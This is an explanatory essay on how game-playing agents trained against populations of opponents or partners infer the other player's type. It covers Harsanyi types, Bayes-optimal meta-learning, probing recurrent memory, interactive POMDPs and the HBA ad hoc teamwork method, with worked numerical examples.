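# How agents trained against many kinds of opponent work out which kind they face

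## Opponent types and training against a population

Many game-playing programs learn by playing large numbers of matches against varied opponents or alongside varied partners. When such a program later meets one of these players, or a new one, it has to work out who the other player is from their moves, during a match in which its own moves already count. Researchers study this problem as part of opponent modelling, or agent modelling where the other player may be a partner. Albrecht and Stone's (2017) survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next actions, its class of behaviour, or its goals and plans. It is often hard to tell from a trained program's play which of these it has learned to predict.

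In StarCraft, a real-time video game, two players gather resources, put up buildings, raise armies and try to destroy each other. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Early in a match, a player's scout may find a military building in the enemy base that has gone up sooner than usual. The opponent may be planning a rush, in which he neglects his economy to attack with a handful of cheap units before the player has any defences. Or he may have put the building there for the scout to see, so that the player wastes money on defences while the opponent trains few soldiers and spends on growth.

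The best response depends on which opponent the player faces. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that building defences wins 80% of games against a rusher and 40% against a bluffer, while expanding the economy wins 20% and 70%. If $p$ is the probability that the opponent is a rusher, defending wins with probability $0.8p + 0.4(1-p)$ and expanding with probability $0.2p + 0.7(1-p)$. The two are equal at $p = 1/3$, so the player should defend when $p$ is higher than that. Scouting the enemy base again is worthwhile if it could move $p$ from one side of $1/3$ to the other.

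Software can do part of this job with fairly simple methods. Albrecht and Stone describe a 2009 system by Weber and Mateas, who collected recorded StarCraft games by expert players, labeled each game with one of six strategies, and reduced each game to a list of when the first unit of each kind appeared. Standard machine-learning methods could then predict the strategy from these times, though the lists did not record what the player hoped to achieve.

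### Policies, best responses and memory

A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. It may be deterministic, or it may assign probabilities to the available actions. A policy describes only how a player acts, so two players who want the same thing can follow different policies. A rusher and a bluffer follow the same policy until the soldiers either appear or fail to appear.

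A *best response* is the policy that earns the most, on average, against a given opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as $BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$, where $\pi_{-i}$ is the policies of everyone except player $i$ and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. A player can also respond to a mixture of opponents, as a StarCraft player does when they cannot yet tell a rush from a bluff. The best response to a mixture may be a poor response to each opponent in it. A player who identifies the opponent can switch to the best response to that opponent, and the potential gain is the difference in payoff between the two responses.

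To identify its opponent, an agent must carry information from earlier moves to later ones. Many game-playing agents do this with a recurrent neural network. At each time step, the network takes in the new observation and a vector of numbers from the previous step, called the agent's *recurrent memory*, and computes an action and an updated vector. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. This also shapes what the network stores, without a programmer deciding what the vector's entries represent. If knowing the opponent helps the agent win, the memory may come to hold information about the opponent.

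To find out whether it does, researchers record the memory at many moments in many matches, label each recording with the fact of interest (say, which opponent was playing), and train a small separate model, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the recording. If the probe succeeds on matches it was not trained on, the information is in the memory, though the agent may not use it.

### One opponent or many

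The easiest opponent to provide for a learning program is a copy of itself, which is always available and always at the right level. Training this way is called self-play, and it has produced very strong programs for backgammon, chess and Go. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's account of its StarCraft II program, uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate a well-known weakness of self-play. An agent that currently favours rock trains against itself and learns to play paper. Its next version learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the agent makes no progress because it forgets the old answer as it learns the new one.

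Such a loop requires a game in which strategies cannot be ranked from worst to best. Zhang and colleagues define this formally as the existence of three policies such that the first beats the second and the second beats the third, but the first does not beat the third. StarCraft roughly meets this condition because its units have balanced strengths and weaknesses. DeepMind also describes how some StarCraft strategies are easier to improve than others, so plain reinforcement learning concentrates on them. The neglected strategies then look weaker than they are because the agent has stopped practising them. The resulting agent is strong against its own recent strategies but vulnerable to any it has not faced for a while.

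The usual remedy is to keep old opponents in training. A *population* is the set of policies used as opponents in training matches. Zhang and colleagues describe a general scheme in which each round trains a new policy against opponents sampled from the population, then adds that policy to it. An agent that faces rock, paper and scissors in equal shares has no reason to keep switching moves, because each move wins, draws and loses equally often.

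Training against a population also rewards an agent for identifying its opponent. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds against one opponent, drawn at random from a player who always shows rock, one who always shows paper and one who always shows scissors. With a point for a win and minus one for a loss, an agent without memory averages zero whatever it does. An agent with memory averages zero in the first round, sees what the opponent shows, and wins the remaining nine. The reward therefore favours a network that tells the three opponents apart, even without an explicit objective to model them. Against a single fixed opponent, the network could just memorise the one right reply.

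How well training against a population works depends on which opponents the population includes. DeepMind reports that playing against a mixture of all past strategies was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. Old copies of an agent share many of its blind spots, and the agent has no chance to learn the signs of an opponent type it never meets in training.

### Leagues and ad hoc teams

In competitive games the population is often a *league*, which grows during training as frozen copies of the learning agents join it and serve as opponents from then on. DeepMind's league for AlphaStar also contained exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents rather than to play well against everyone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the resulting program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In an ordinary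 competitive match, each side knows that the other wants to win, so an agent has to work out how its opponent plans to do it, and the opponent benefits from hiding that plan.

In *ad hoc teamwork*, the cooperative setting, an agent must work with partners without having trained with them or agreed on anything beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drop-in soccer, where strangers form a team on the spot. A newcomer may guess that a fast teammate is a good striker and play accordingly, but cannot assign roles in advance or change how the others play. All the teammates share an objective, though some may also have private ones, as when a contract pays a forward for goals and a midfielder for assists. Here too, agents trained with one fixed set of partners often perform well with them and badly with partners they have not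 seen before. Partners usually have no motive to hide what they are doing, and they can have different goals, so it is easier to study whether an agent's estimate of its partner is about goals here than in competitive settings.

### What a type is

In both settings, researchers refer to the other player's *type*. The term comes from game theory, where Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, set out to analyse games whose players do not know one another's payoffs. His example is a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. The first firm's price depends on what it believes the second firm's payoffs are, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's payoffs, on what it thinks the second firm thinks the first firm believes, and so on without end.

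Harsanyi ended the regress by putting everything private about a player into a single attribute vector, $c_i = (a_i, b_i)$. Here $a_i$ is what player $i$ knows about the payoff functions that the others do not, and $b_i$ contains the parameters of the player's own beliefs. Each possible value of the vector is a type. At the start of the game, a chance event draws everyone's types from a probability distribution that all players know, and each player learns only their own type. Harsanyi also described the same mathematics as a lottery that selects the players from hypothetical populations of mixed types. This closely resembles a modern training run, except that his populations contain individuals with different costs and beliefs, while a training population contains policies.

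In Harsanyi's theory, type and behaviour are separate, and a strategy connects them. In the full version of the game, a strategy is a function that assigns a plan of action to every type the player might turn out to be. For example, a firm with low costs might cut its price where a firm with high costs would keep its price the same. A rival that sees the price fall can infer something about the firm's costs, but only by assuming something about how firms with such costs behave.

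In ad hoc teamwork, "type" has come to mean a model of how an agent behaves. Mirsky and colleagues describe type-based methods as representing past experience by a set of hypothesised types, each of which models a policy for selecting actions. For Albrecht and Stone, a type completely specifies the agent's behaviour, mapping observed history to action probabilities. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, recommend treating a type as a "blackbox" programme of any internal structure, and they have good reasons. Predicting actions from payoffs usually requires assuming that the other player is rational, and they point to evidence that people often are not. A library of black boxes does not need this assumption and can include players with no sensible goals.

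Albrecht and colleagues say that their use of "type" agrees with Harsanyi's, since his types fix the parameters of both payoff and strategy functions, and their formal definition gives every type a payoff function as well as a strategy. But their agent does not use the other player's payoffs. It updates its confidence in a type by comparing the actions predicted for that type with the actions it saw, and it plans its own moves from the same predictions. It would therefore treat two types with opposite payoffs and identical strategies the same way.

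Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), keep the older sense of "type", which includes an agent's beliefs, its rewards and its criterion for a good outcome. They divide models of other agents into *intentional* models, in which the other agent has beliefs and preferences and chooses rationally, and *subintentional* models, which leave these out. In a simple subintentional model, the other agent draws its actions from a fixed, unknown distribution. Under this scheme, a policy specified without beliefs or preferences is a subintentional model.

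When a type is defined as a policy, an opponent's type can be fully identified without reference to its goal. If an experimenter trains an agent against twenty frozen policies and numbers them from one to twenty, a probe that recovers the number has identified the type. Albrecht and Stone draw the same line between methods. They say type-based reasoning predicts actions in given situations but not their "intended end-product", which is studied separately as plan recognition. Plan recognition has its own limitation, since knowing a goal often leaves open which of several steps comes next. The newer definition of a type therefore leads researchers to focus on behaviour before they have run an experiment, but it does not settle what a trained network contains. If the twenty policies pursue only three different goals, tracking those goals might be the most efficient way to predict all twenty.

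### Two readings of a type estimate

A *type estimate* is anything in an agent that carries information about the other player's type, whether a table of probabilities written by a programmer or a pattern in recurrent memory. It can be interpreted as either *goal attribution* or *behavioural clustering*. In goal attribution, the agent represents the other player's goal, and can therefore predict what that player will do in situations where the agent has not yet seen it act. In behavioural clustering, the agent groups players by regularities in what they do, without representing what their actions are for.

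Predator-prey, a game often used in ad hoc teamwork research, can test whether an agent attributes a goal to its partner or only sorts partners by the direction they walk. A grid contains a red prey and a blue prey, and two predators must work together to catch either one. Some partners hunt red and others hunt blue. In every training match, red stays in the north and blue in the south. The learning agent meets a new partner, watches it walk north for ten steps, and follows. Then the experimenter swaps the two prey. If the agent has attributed a goal, it expects the partner to turn round and go after red, and it should head south itself. If it has only classed its partner as one that goes north, it will keep going north and reach the blue prey alone. The training matches could not have distinguished these two possibilities, and a probe for the partner's identity would have succeeded equally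 well in either case.

A sceptic can repair the clustering account. If the prey had roamed during training, sorting partners by compass direction would have failed, and the agent might instead have sorted them by whether they step closer to the red prey. That rule still works after the swap, but it fails when a wall stands between the partner and the red prey. A partner who wants red must first walk away from it to get around the wall, while the rule wrongly predicts that the partner will press against the wall. An agent trained with walls would learn a better rule. The more varied the training, the more unusual a situation must be for the two readings to predict different moves.

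## What theory says a population-trained agent will infer

As the rock-paper-scissors example showed, an agent trained only on reward can learn to tell its opponents apart. Theory also predicts how the agent should act when the evidence leaves it unsure which opponent it faces.

Suppose an invented population has three opponents, A, B and C, each equally likely to appear in a match. A match has many rounds, and in each round the opponent attacks early or late. A and B want to win, while C wants to destroy as much of the agent's property as possible, whether or not it wins. In this game an early attack serves both purposes, so A and C play identically.

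| Opponent | Goal | Chance of attacking early | Probability before play | Probability after two early attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | win | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| B | win | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.030 |
| C | cause damage | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.485 |

Counting matches gives the last column. In 3,000 training matches the agent meets each opponent about 1,000 times. Two early attacks open about 640 of the matches against A (0.8 × 0.8 of them), 40 of those against B and 640 of those against C, which makes 1,320 in all. The agent has seen the same thing in every one of the 1,320, so it cannot play one way against A and another way against B. The policy that earns the most is the one that does best on average when 48.5% of the opponents are A, 3% are B and 48.5% are C. These proportions are the *posterior*, the probability of each type once the agent has taken its observations into account. Bayes' rule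 gives the same numbers:

$$P(\theta \mid h) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(h \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(h \mid \theta')}$$

where $\theta$ is the type and $h$ is the history of play. The agent does not have to compute this formula. It only has to adjust its play after two early attacks until it stops finding improvements.

### From reward to Bayes' rule

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the general argument. Their subject is meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each task comes from a hidden *generator*, a source of observations with its own statistics. In a game, the generator is the opponent together with the rules. The trainer repeatedly draws a generator $\theta$ from a fixed distribution $P(\theta)$, lets it produce a sequence of observations $\tau$, and adjusts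 the system's strategy $\pi$ to reduce the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\,\ell(\pi; \tau)$$

The loss $\ell$ depends on the strategy and the observations but not on $\theta$. The system therefore faces a single mixture of all the generators, $P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) P(\tau \mid \theta)$. Suppose its task is to predict the observations, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The average loss is then lowest when $\pi(\tau) = P(\tau)$, and the prediction for the next observation $x_t$, given the earlier ones $x_{<t}$, is

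$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The agent's prediction is the average of the generators' predictions, weighted by each generator's posterior probability. Suppose that after two early attacks, the posterior is 0.97 for a generator that attacks early 80% of the time and 0.03 for one that does so 20% of the time. The chance of a third early attack is then 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.2, or about 0.78.

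An agent that plays for reward has a harder problem, because its moves affect what it sees and nobody shows it the best ones. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the agent starts by playing randomly, learns to estimate how much future reward each action brings, and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. If training succeeds completely, the result is the *Bayes-optimal* policy, which has the highest average return of any policy that does not know in advance which opponent it will meet. The opponent's replies are evidence about which opponent it is, but the agent's own moves are not, since it chose them without knowing. A Bayes-optimal player also gives up immediate reward to gain information when doing so raises its average return, as when a StarCraft player sends a second scout.

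Ortega and colleagues also describe training by imitation, in which a teacher who knows the opponent shows the agent the best response. The agent learns to choose each response with the posterior probability that it is the best one, a rule called Thompson sampling. With the win rates from the earlier StarCraft example, if a rusher and a bluffer are equally likely, the imitator defends half the time and wins 52.5% of its games, while the Bayes-optimal agent always defends and wins 60%. The imitator would also never learn to scout, because its teacher already knows the opponent and doesn't need to.

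In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They treat the best response to a mixture of opponents as a Bayes-optimal policy that uses the mixture as its prior over which opponent it faces. They report signs that trained agents update this prior as they observe their opponent.

### What the memory has to hold

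To act on the posterior, an agent needs only a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that predicts what comes next as well as the full record does. Against A, B and C, the number of early attacks minus the number of late ones, $d$, is sufficient. Each early attack multiplies the odds against B by four, and each late attack divides them by four, so the probability of B is $1/(1 + 2 \cdot 4^d)$. An agent that remembered only $d$ could play optimally against this population, although nothing in its memory would correspond to a goal.

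Recurrent networks can learn to keep such counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a small one to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In theory, the predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads the chance of another head is $(n_H + 1)/(n + 2)$. The possible pairs of counts form a grid, where heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads. The researchers plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions and found a very similar grid, though they had not programmed the network to count.

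The network may also store more than it needs, because training rewards good predictions and does nothing to make the memory compact. As a result, two networks with different random starting weights can store information in different ways and work equally well.

This describes the best possible strategy, which a trained agent may not reach. The network must be able to represent it, and training must find it. Later opponents must also come from the distribution the agent trained on, which is a problem for leagues because each new member changes the distribution while the agent is still learning. When the agent meets a history that never occurred in training, such as a longer match, its behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

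Ortega and colleagues show that a system with limited memory can also learn to adapt in this way without a population, from one long stream of observations, if the source of that stream moves between different internal states. A single opponent who occasionally changes plans could have the same effect. The trainer then has little control over what the system learns to infer.

### A test on small problems

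*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of these, a network predicted draws from a distribution with a hidden parameter, such as the bias of a coin or the mean of a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which a player has to discover by playing which of two slot-machine levers pays better. The researchers drew new parameters for each 20-step episode and hid them from the network. They trained ten networks for each task, all with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent memory.

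They first compared behaviour. In the prediction tasks, they gave a trained network and the optimal predictor the same observations and added up the differences between their forecasts over the episode. In the bandits, where several policies can be equally good, they compared rewards. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but later converged on the optimal behaviour. Networks with no recurrent memory, which saw only a window of the last few steps, did much worse when that window was short.

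Two agents can behave alike for different internal reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories. They trained a small network to translate the trained agent's memory state into a state of the optimal agent. Starting from the translated state, the optimal agent produced nearly the same output as the trained one. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the trained networks store unnecessary detail. For example, the optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the trained network may be in two different states. A translation gives only one output for each optimal state, so it can't reproduce both.

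The translated memory states were often about as accurate for a network with random weights as for a trained one, notably in the bandit tasks. The researchers suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state, so the information is there before training, though the network does not act on it. Anyone who probes a trained agent's memory for its opponent's type should therefore try the same probe on an untrained copy.

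The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can produce Bayesian updating without labels. But a coin, unlike an opponent, cannot react to the predictor or try to mislead it, and 20 steps is short for a game. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may settle on a worse one.

### Goals that leave no trace in play

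A and C are equally likely after two early attacks and still equally likely after 200, because both produce any given sequence of attacks with the same probability. Probing the opponent doesn't help the agent tell them apart either, because the agent's memory depends only on what it has seen. The agent ends up nearly certain that its opponent attacks early, but doesn't know what the attacks are for. Ortega and colleagues note that with enough data a Bayesian predictor's forecasts converge on those of the true generator, but its posterior over generators need not converge. Albrecht and colleagues have related results for types that a programmer writes by hand.

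After two early attacks, the probability that the opponent is an early attacker is 0.97, but summing the same posterior by goal gives a probability of only 0.485 + 0.030 = 0.515 that it wants to win, down from two thirds at the start.

This uncertainty doesn't reduce the agent's reward as long as the game stays the same. The reward depends on what the opponent does, and A and C do the same things, so the same response is best against both. The agent would gain by telling them apart only if its best responses to them differed.

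Suppose the game changes, and the agent now has a flag in one corner of the map and storehouses in another. Capturing the flag wins the match, while burning the storehouses does damage but doesn't help the attacker win. The agent has one guard. If it estimates the opponent's goal, it predicts that A and B will go for the flag and C for the storehouses, even though it has never seen any of them do either. After two early attacks in the old game, it puts the guard at the flag and is right with probability 0.515. If it knew the opponent's goal, it would be right every time. One attack on the new map reveals the goal, which the agent can then use on a third map. An agent that has stored only the style of play can predict when the attack will probably come, but not where.

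Nothing in the original training would have rewarded the agent for forming a goal estimate. To earn its reward, the agent needs to estimate only what changes its best action. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, use this idea to reduce the number of models an agent keeps of others. They merge models that lead to the same behaviour in the agent's decision, and models that lead to different behaviour but to outcomes the agent likes equally well. If the designer accepts a fixed loss of accuracy, they also merge models when confusing them would lower the agent's reward by less than a set amount.

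A trained network may still retain information that doesn't affect its play. If A's scouts always circled the map clockwise and C's anticlockwise, the network might retain the direction, as the networks in the coin experiments probably retained the order of the tosses. A probe could then separate A from C perfectly, even though the distinction didn't help the agent play and the agent had no information about either opponent's goals.

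An agent's estimate of its opponent can also encode only what varies in the training population. If every opponent in training has the same goal, that goal has probability one both before and after the match, so the agent has nothing to infer about it. The agent can still play as though its opponent were trying to win, but this assumption can be stored in the network's fixed weights along with the rules of the game. In a zero-sum league every opponent plays to win, including the exploiters, and only their plans and styles vary, such as a rush, an air attack or a habit of expanding early.

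Plans include smaller goals, such as seizing a hill, so even in a league where everyone wants to win, researchers can test whether an agent expects an opponent to take a detour when the road is blocked. But such a league gives an agent no practice at telling players who want to win from players who want something else. If an agent trained only against A and B then met C, it would put the probability that it faced A at 0.94 after two early attacks. If it had also learned that A wants to win, it would be confidently wrong about what C wants.

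### Beliefs and preferences in interactive POMDPs

A programmer can put goals into an agent's models directly. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, describes an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and keeps a probability for each possible state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* extends this to interactive POMDPs, in which a state consists of a physical situation and a model of the other agent. The agent updates its probabilities for these pairs after every observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that the probabilities are a sufficient statistic for the agent's past observations. A trained agent's recurrent memory also summarizes past observations, but in an interactive POMDP the designer decides what the summary represents.

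The framework's *subintentional* models leave out beliefs and preferences. They can be as simple as a rule that chooses every action equally often, or they can be finite-state controllers, which move between a few internal states and act according to the current one. An *intentional* model specifies the other agent's beliefs, the actions open to it, how its actions affect the world, how well it can observe, what rewards it gets and how it weighs rewards over time. The modelling agent predicts what the other agent will do by solving that agent's decision problem, then giving equal probability to every optimal action and zero to the rest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls treating others as rational in this way the intentional stance.

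With an intentional model of C, the agent could predict an attack on the storehouses from the new map alone. A controller that reproduced C's early attacks in the old game would have no reward function to apply to the new one. But the intentional model's prediction fails if the other agent is not rational, and solving that agent's decision problem takes a lot of computation. Intentional models also bring back Harsanyi's regress of beliefs about beliefs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a fixed depth $l$. If the agent considers at most $M$ models at each level, it has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs.

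The agent can skip some of this work by merging models. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, call two models *behaviourally equivalent* if solving them gives the same plan. They illustrate this with a game in which one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. A player can open a door, or give up a little reward to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Three players who put the chance that the tiger is on the left at 1%, 5% and 50% all begin by listening. If the growl comes from the right, the 1% and 5% players open the left door, while the 50% player listens again. The 1% and 5% models are equivalent in this example, so the agent can keep one of them and give it their combined probability.

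Zeng and Doshi prove that merging equivalent models leaves the agent's best plan unchanged. The agent's immediate reward depends on the physical state and on what both agents do. All the models in a group predict the same actions, so giving one model the whole group's probability changes neither the expected reward of each of the agent's actions nor the chances of its next observations. The proof starts with one step left and adds a step at a time to cover plans of any length. In a four-step tiger game, merging cut the computing time from 5.8 seconds to 0.47. In another task, where a drone hunts a fugitive, 30 models of the fugitive fell into 16 groups.

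Most of Zeng and Doshi's analysis assumes that the models differ only in their beliefs. They add that merging also works when the other agent's reward function is uncertain, because merging compares plans, not the specifications behind them. So in the original game, the agent can merge A and C without losing anything, even though one wants to win and the other wants to cause damage.

The guarantee covers only the game the agent has modelled. Suppose it merges A and C, keeps A as the representative, and then moves to the map with the flag and the storehouses. If it solves A's problem again, it will expect an attack on the flag with certainty, since B wants the flag too. If it had kept C, it would expect an attack on the storehouses with probability 0.97. If it had kept the models separate, it would consider the two targets almost equally likely. The proof also assumes that the agent's reward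 does not depend directly on the other agent's internal state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow for this dependence but expect it to be unusual. It would arise for an agent rewarded for helping others get what they want.

Even in a fixed game, an agent can group others too coarsely. Zeng and Doshi also tried merging models that prescribe the same action at the current step, whatever they prescribe later. This leaves at most one group per action and saves more time. But in six-step versions of the drone task, agents using it earned only about 57% to 62% as much reward as agents using an approximate method based on whole plans.

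### Four tests for a goal estimate

To find out whether a trained agent attributes goals to its opponents, researchers need situations where the same goal leads to different behaviour or different goals lead to the same behaviour. Four tests create such situations in different ways.

1. Do players with one goal but different styles look alike in the agent's memory? A and B both want to win but attack at different times. A researcher can train a probe to recognise the goal from matches against some players, then try it on others who pursue the same goal in an unfamiliar style. If the memory represents only style, the probe should fail.

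2. Does the memory separate players with one style but different goals? A and C are indistinguishable in the original game, so the agent must first see each of them somewhere that their goals show, such as the map with the flag and storehouses. The researcher then returns to the original game within the same match and checks whether the memory still separates them. The researcher also has to rule out incidental differences, such as the direction in which the scouts move.

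3. Can the agent predict actions in a changed situation? After the agent has seen what an opponent is after, the researcher moves the flag and storehouses or blocks the usual route, and watches where the agent places its guard before the opponent has moved. The new arrangement has to be one in which the opponent's old habits would lead somewhere else.

4. Does editing the estimate change the agent's play? The researcher overwrites the part of the memory that the probe reads as a wish to win with the pattern recorded for a wish to cause damage. If the agent uses this information, it should move its guard from the flag to the storehouses. On a familiar map, a learned response to each style could produce the same switch, so the edit is better evidence of goal attribution on a map the agent has never played.

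## Systems with a type estimate built in

In many ad hoc teamwork systems, the designers decide what the estimate of the partner contains, so researchers don't need the probes and staged situations used to find out what a trained network has stored about its opponent. Older systems keep a list of policies the partner might be following and a probability for each. Newer ones use a neural network to compute a vector of numbers instead, but their designers still choose what the vector has to predict.

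### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a general version of the older method, called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The name combines Harsanyi's types with the Bellman equation, which computes the long-term value of an action from its immediate payoff and the value of the situation it leads to.

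1. Before the match, the user supplies a library of types. Each type is a program that reads the history of the match and returns a probability for every action the partner could take next.
2. The agent gives each type a prior probability, often the same for all of them.
3. When the partner acts, the agent updates the posterior by Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that action and rescaling.
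4. The agent looks ahead from each of its own possible actions, using the types to predict the partner's replies, and takes the action with the highest expected return.

With one partner, the return the agent expects from action $a_i$ after history $H$ is

$$E(a_i \mid H) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid H) \sum_{a_j} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid H)\, Q(a_i, a_j, H)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_j \mid H)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ gives to the partner's action $a_j$. $Q$ is the immediate payoff when the two players take these actions, plus the discounted value of playing as well as possible from then on.

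Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's main test game was level-based foraging, in which players walk around a grid collecting food. Each player and food item has a level. Players standing next to a food item can pick it up if their levels add up to at least the food's level, and each of them receives a payoff equal to the food's level. Any other step carries a penalty of 0.01.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the agent and its partner are both at level 1. A level-2 food lies just west of the partner, and a level-1 food lies farther away to the east. One type in the library heads for the nearest food, and another heads for the nearest food it can lift alone. To allow for slips, each type takes the expected step with probability 0.9 and the opposite step with probability 0.1. The agent has time either to go to the level-2 food, where it earns 2 if the partner joins it and nothing otherwise, or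 to collect another level-1 food by itself and earn 1.

If the two types are equally likely, each plan is worth 1. If the partner then steps west, the probability of the nearest-food type rises to 0.9, and going to the level-2 food is worth 1.8 (ignoring later slips). If the partner steps east, the agent should collect its own food and earn 1. Waiting one step to see which way the partner goes is therefore worth (1.8 + 1)/2 − 0.01 = 1.39, compared with 1 for choosing immediately.

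Albrecht and colleagues note that their version of HBA needs no separate rule for exploring, because its lookahead includes the effect of each action on its later beliefs. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original definition, the posterior stays fixed during the lookahead, so the agent in this example would calculate no benefit from waiting.

### Foragers and exhibition visitors

In their hardest simulations, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 foraging games with three players and eight foods. HBA's library contained four types, each a simple rule such as going to the nearest food. None of the partners matched the library exactly. They could see only part of the grid, while the library's types could see all of it. Some were learning algorithms, and each partner had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning it switched type at random every 10 to 30 steps.

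HBA's team collected all the food in about 83% of games. Teams using three learning algorithms that started without a library did so in 73% to 75%. In the games it finished, HBA also earned more than twice as much per time step as they did, and more than three times as much when it gave recent moves more weight. Two of the learning algorithms counted what each player did in each state, so they had little data for states they had rarely seen, while each type in HBA's library makes a prediction for every state.

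Six human volunteers did better still, each playing the same 1,000 games and finishing all of them. They were more efficient than even a version of HBA that knew its partners' true types, so knowing the partner's type was evidently not enough to play well. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy put the difference down partly to people's greater ability to plan.

HBA's posterior often favoured one of the simple foraging rules when the partner was a learning algorithm. The learners had come to behave much like those rules, so predictions based on the wrong type were still useful. Adding types that could learn a partner's habits during play brought no significant improvement.

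Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA on 427 visitors to a Royal Society science exhibition in 2012. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a learning algorithm. Of the visitors, 186 chose the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. HBA's library for this game had five rules, including tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. The two algorithms earned about the same on average. But in over 28% of its games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the learning algorithm. HBA could predict several rounds ahead how a tit-for-tat player would respond to cooperation, and plan accordingly.

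The other 241 visitors played rock-paper-scissors, where HBA's winning rate was 53.71% and the learning algorithm's was 43.98%. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy credit this to HBA quickly detecting when a player changed strategy. They estimated from HBA's posterior that, on average, visitors used 8.25 types in this game and kept each for 2.46 rounds. But the library contained only simple rules, so HBA could have classified a visitor who followed one complicated strategy throughout as someone who kept switching between simple ones.

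### When the posterior converges

Albrecht and colleagues prove that HBA's probabilities for the partner's future play converge to the true ones if the partner keeps the same type for the whole match, the library contains that type, and the prior gives every type a positive probability.

Even then, the agent may never find out which type it faces. In one of their examples, the partner cooperates as long as the agent does. Each time the agent defects, the partner switches to defecting forever with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. Suppose the two types start out equally likely and the partner switches after the agent's first defection. The probability of the 0.5 type rises to 5/6 and stays there, because both types would now defect in every round. From then on, the agent predicts the partner's actions perfectly but remains unsure of its type.

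A partner who changes type causes a worse problem. Suppose chance decides in each round whether the partner is a type that always plays A or one that always plays B. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has assigned probability zero to one of them. Multiplying the probabilities then leaves both types at zero, and the posterior is undefined. HBA can avoid this by adding the probabilities a type assigned to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. A wrong prediction then adds nothing to a type's score but doesn't eliminate the type.

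Adding can also fail. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the library contains this type and another that tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Each round adds 1 to the score of the true type and 0.5 to the score of the coin-tosser. The posterior therefore stays at 2/3 and 1/3 however long the match lasts, whereas multiplying would converge on the true type. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding gives the correct answer if, in the long run, the types hardly ever choose the same action and hardly ever act at random. They advise designers to pick types that rarely choose the same action, since similar types produce similar plans and waste computation.

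The prior can also matter long after the agent has identified its partner. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 two-player games, using a library that contained the true type and nine random ones. HBA often recognised the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20, but the prior could still significantly affect its long-term payoffs. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other players adapted to those moves, so the matches took different courses.

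### When the true type is missing

A posterior only compares the types in the library with one another. If none of them describes the partner well, the least bad type may still get a probability close to 1. Albrecht and colleagues therefore say that the posterior is "no measure of truth".

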